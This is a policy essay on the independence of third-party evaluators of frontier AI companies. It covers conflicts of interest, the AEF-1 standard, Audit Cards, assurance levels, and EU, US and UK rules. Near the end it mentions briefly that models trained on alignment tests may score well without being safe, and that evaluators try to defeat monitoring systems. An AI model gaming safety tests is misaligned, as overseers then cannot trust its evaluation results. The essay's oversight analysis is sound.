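In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to bring Claude to large firms, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Nine months later, Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* that Anthropic had chosen Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with revenue of about $70 billion a year, hardly depends on Anthropic, and it could do honest work. But it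 sells services built on the product it is assessing, and a finding that Claude was unsafe would hurt those sales.

The day before Chen's report, AI Evaluator Forum proposed a stricter rule in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It asked companies not to embed any organisation with which they have "other significant commercial business", a condition Accenture would struggle to meet. In October, the law professor Evelyn Aswad, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), questioned whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

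Much of the pressure for tighter rules comes from firms that would profit from them. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Desai argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. She discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance. Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), writing for EY in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, urge directors to take a more active role in oversight. EY sells directors advice and already audits the accounts of Google's parent company and Meta.

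These firms can be right despite their commercial interest. One way to sort their proposals is by whether they would also keep competitors out. Formal accreditation would favour firms that already hold it, much as Stigler would have predicted, and could exclude a small non-profit that is better at testing models. Desai's request that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before starting work deserves more trust, because it would burden her own firm as much as any other.

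### AEF-1, clause by clause

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, released on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve members. AEF-1 covers access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, openness and sensitive information. The Forum's letter of September 2026 covers many of the same topics for evaluators who work inside a company, and is a useful benchmark for each part of the standard.

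The standard's conditions on access apply only to the current evaluation. A developer can meet them all and still leave the evaluator unsure whether it will be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the standard cannot fix this weakness. The letter's proposals would give embedded evaluators deeper access than the standard does, equal to that of highly privileged employees and including private conversations with staff. They would also protect evaluators against retaliation and continue their funding after an unflattering result. Neither document guarantees access to the next model, which an evaluator has to secure by contract or law.

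AEF-1 is weakest on conflicts of interest. It checks whether an evaluator's people work for the developer, but Bak-Coleman finds that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns part of them, but the standard doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. It is also lenient about family and friends, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

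Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a comic example. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the evaluator through a charity. While the evaluator is testing the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Each tie resembles one that exists in the field, though nobody has shown a real case that combines them all. A revised AEF-1 could reveal most of these ties with questions about jobs held in the past two years, current job talks, close relatives' shares, and major donors' investments.

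The principle for control of the analysis is that the evaluator chooses its methods and reaches its own conclusions. The letter includes a request for "full editorial control", and SecureBio's own terms are close to that. The Forum cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 as an early adoption of the standard, but that study allowed silent exits. A month later, METR again accepted OpenAI's right to approve a report. A member of the Forum may not always work on the Forum's terms, so readers need to check the terms of each report.

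In the letter, openness means disclosing the methods, findings, kind of access and terms of the work. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak directly to the board. AEF-1 requires less, since an evaluator can meet it without publishing its own report.

The last part of the letter, on sensitive information, would give a company a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. That would stop a company from cutting a passage just because it was embarrassing. It might not have helped METR much in November, because a company can plausibly claim that anything that would speed up its rivals is critical intellectual property. The clause should have somebody other than the company decide what is critical.

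The Forum's members are also setting rules for themselves. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces their close ties to one another and to the industry. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. AEF-1 is lax on past employment and donors' investments, where strict rules would be inconvenient for many members. Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations captured, but the gaps in the standard don't prove that, and the claim is hard to reconcile with METR's public criticism of Anthropic in May.

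### Audit Cards

Even a good set of terms is of little use to a reader who cannot find it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a standard summary to go with every evaluation. It would cover six things:

- who the auditors are, including their backgrounds and conflicts of interest
- what the evaluation covered
- which methods they used
- what access and resources they had
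- what protected the process from interference
- who reviewed the work, and how anyone can challenge it

They compared this list with existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

METR disclosed that its test of Claude Opus 5.5 was short and unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the summary. A journalist with an hour to write about a launch would find those terms much faster on a card, and could compare them with those on the card for a rival's model.

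Cards would also expose what evaluators prefer not to mention, because an empty box is more noticeable than a missing paragraph.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage of AVERI and his co-authors published in January 2026, goes beyond disclosure and grades audits by how much confidence they can justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and resembles the better outside tests that developers commission now. At AAL-4, auditors continuously verify a company's conduct, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. According to Kahn, an AAL-4 audit would be strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper proposes AAL-1 as the baseline for the industry and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

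The independence rules are stricter at higher levels. At the first two levels, the audited company may pay its auditor if there are safeguards against the conflict of interest. From AAL-3 up, someone else must pay the auditor.

This is because higher-level audits have to rule out deception by the company. An auditor at the lower levels can largely trust that the company's documents are genuine and complete, and look for errors in them, but at the higher levels it has to consider that the company may have hidden a model or falsified a log. Searching for such deception takes time and usually finds nothing, and the discovery that would most justify the expense is also the one most likely to lose the auditor the client. Safeguards such as disclosure help outsiders judge an auditor's opinion, but they don't give the auditor a reason to keep searching.

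The people who rely on a high-level audit also demand more independence from the auditor. A customer may accept a report from an auditor paid by the developer, but a foreign government deciding whether to slow its own AI programme would not. Nuclear inspection works on a similar principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency pays for inspections from its member states' contributions, so no country hires its own inspectors, although countries can object to individual ones.

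On this scale, an auditor that the developer hires and pays, as under the White House accord, can reach AAL-2 at most, however skilled it is and however much it sees. To go higher, the companies would need a levy or a pooled fund, such as the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Its complaint that safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they select fairly describes most of the private market, but it is too sweeping because AISI is neither a developer nor a vendor that developers select.

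### What the law requires of outside evaluators

The European Union comes closest to making outside evaluation compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and reduce the dangers, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one accepted way to comply. Companies that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, in addition to doing their own tests.

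The code allows two exceptions. One is for a model that is about as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The other is for a developer that searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. A developer that defines "qualified" strictly could use the second exception more easily, but it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

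Unlike the accord, the code defines "independent". Outside evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for their management, and the developer must not control their conclusions. The code sets no threshold for financial dependence, so an evaluator that earned 40 per cent of its income from one developer could argue that it qualified. Adopting the 10 and 15 per cent thresholds that accountants use would settle such cases. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on what to expect of evaluators and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

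The code also protects some evaluators after a model's release. Signatories promise to give them free access, including to versions with fewer safeguards, and not to train on their test questions without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against evaluators who publish their findings and follow basic rules. A developer can ask evaluators to delay publication, but usually by no more than 30 working days. METR would have benefited from a clause like that in several of its contracts.

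Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the AI Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. No evaluator in Britain or the United States has a comparable power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only disclosure. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and report with each new model how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by reporting that none did. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now follows California's law closely.

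| Place | Must an outsider evaluate the model? | Test of independence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, for companies that sign the code | Yes, with two exceptions | No dependence on the developer, and no control by it | Fines under the AI Act |
| California | No, but the developer must disclose outsiders' part | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | No, but similar disclosure | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
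| UK | No | None | None |

Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Duball says Congress is at an impasse, and Trump continues to oppose legislation.

### Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

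In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Ministers defend voluntary testing, although the AI minister has not ruled out legislation.

The voluntary system has a good record. AISI has tested models from all the leading developers, including Claude Mythos. Developers also give it help that would be hard to specify in a statute, such as an engineer's time or a hint that a model is coming. A company that resented the law might hand over only what the law listed. Britain also has limited power to compel developers. It could stop a developer from selling an untested model to British customers, but it could not force an American company to share a model that the US government wanted to keep in the country.

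Supporters of legally required testing, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, reply that voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a test matters most, just before a company rushes to launch a dangerous model. A legal right to test would also let AISI criticise a developer without worrying about losing access to its next model. Parliament could settle arguments like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro by defining release as the day the public can first use a model.

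These positions can be combined. A law could guarantee a minimum, such as 20 working days of access to both the version intended for release and one without safeguards, and agreements with each company could cover anything beyond that. But a law that dealt only with access would leave AISI as dependent on ministers as before. The same bill would also need to require the institute to publish its findings. Otherwise, ministers would gain the power to obtain bad news about a model and could still withhold it.

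### Terms an evaluator could demand

An evaluator need not wait for Parliament or Congress. A contract can remove several kinds of dependence now:

| Term | Dependence it removes |
|---|---|
| **Access.** The developer supplies the intended release version, and one without safeguards, 20 working days before launch. It does the same for its next two major models, whatever the evaluator publishes. | Fear of losing access |
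| **Fee.** The developer pays the full fee for three years into an account that a third party holds. It cannot cancel because of a finding, and the contract cannot be renewed. | Hope of another contract |
| **Disclosure of income.** The evaluator publishes the fee and the list-price value of any free model use. | Hidden reliance on one client |
| **Job talks.** Each side tells the other if anyone on the assessment discusses a job with the developer. That person leaves the assessment the same day. | Pressure on staff who are negotiating a job |
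| **Conclusions.** The evaluator chooses the tests and writes the conclusions. The developer may correct facts, and the evaluator publishes a list of the corrections. | The developer's influence over findings |
| **Redaction.** The developer has ten working days to request cuts, on stated grounds. A lawyer whom both sides accepted in advance settles disputes. If the developer misses the deadline, the evaluator may publish. | The developer's power to bury or delay a report |
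| **Withdrawal.** The evaluator announces the assessment when it starts, and may tell the public if the developer pulls out. | The silent exit |
| **Warnings.** The evaluator may report a serious danger at once to the board's independent committee and to a government institute. | Reliance on managers to pass on bad news |
| **Fixes.** Before launch, the developer answers each recommendation in writing and lets the evaluator test any repair. | Reliance on the developer's word that it fixed a fault |

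Developers will object to some of these terms. Announcing an assessment could reveal that a new model exists, so the evaluator might name the company but not the model. A contract that cannot be renewed wastes what the evaluator learned about a client over three years, though the evaluator could hand its notes to its successor. Under the clause on fixes, a developer that launches with an untested fix would breach its contract, but the evaluator could not block the launch.

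Few evaluators could get a company to agree to all nine terms. An evaluator with little bargaining power should probably hold out for control of its conclusions and the right to announce a withdrawal, because readers can allow for a short test or a large fee if they know about it, but not for a report that never appears. It should also insist on publishing the contract, because outsiders cannot rely on a promise of independence they cannot read.

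December 2026 is a good time for evaluators to ask for stronger contract terms, because six large companies have promised to hire an auditor within four weeks and there are few competent auditors. If the leading evaluators each refused work on weaker terms, a developer could still hire a less demanding firm, but it would have to explain the choice. The AI Evaluator Forum could help by publishing a model contract to go with its standard.

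A contract can do little about an outlook that testers share with the companies they test, or about a tester who hopes for a job at one of those companies but has not applied. It also does not bind a government that wants a finding kept quiet.

### Objections to stricter rules

The cost of these measures is trivial for the largest developers. A $1 million audit is about 0.005 per cent of $19 billion in annual capital spending. The same audit could be prohibitively expensive for a start-up, and Desai warns that smaller firms may be unable to take part if assurance costs too much. Rule-makers can address this by reserving the heaviest requirements for the most capable models, as the EU and California already do in different ways.

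The more serious objection is that there are too few experts. METR has six people at Anthropic. If all six signatories of the accord wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 people, and METR had a staff of 35 in August. In its letter, the Forum asks each company to embed several organisations, which would multiply the demand. Strict rules on independence would shrink the supply further by excluding large firms such as Accenture that have plenty of staff but sell the developers' products.

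Teams that combine technical evaluators with assurance professionals would stretch the supply of evaluators. Desai observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. An accounting firm could check whether a monitoring system was running and whether staff followed the rules, leaving METR's researchers free to try to defeat the system. The technical evaluators would still have to sign the conclusions about risk, because a firm that cannot judge a model's abilities might certify that a useless safeguard was working as designed.

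Auditing could also turn into box-ticking. Cotra worries that the field is talking about verification and audits too soon, when the science is so young. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, for instance, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor could confirm every score and learn little about the danger. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

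This is a strong objection to a fixed checklist of safety tests, but a much weaker one to rules on independence. We can establish who paid the auditor, how many days it had, and whether the developer cut a paragraph from the report without a mature science of AI risk. Those terms can be standard now, while auditors remain free to change their tests but have to explain their reasoning in full.

Companies can capture regulators too, and they would have more reason to capture a single powerful one than a dozen small evaluators. A clearinghouse like the one the Federation of American Scientists proposes would decide which evaluators could work and which got paid, so an industry that won it over would control the whole market. The task force that oversees the accord answers to a president who has praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The history of credit ratings suggests that an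 official list of approved firms can guarantee them business even if their work is poor.

One protection is to bar the body that accredits evaluators from funding them or assigning them to companies. That body should also publish its reasons for rejecting an applicant. More important, evaluators without its approval should still be able to test released models and publish what they find, with the protection from retaliation that the European code offers. The Forum asks for something similar in its letter, where it calls embedded evaluation a complement to wider access for independent researchers. If an approved auditor then passed a model that outsiders could easily break, the accreditor would have to explain why it had approved that auditor.
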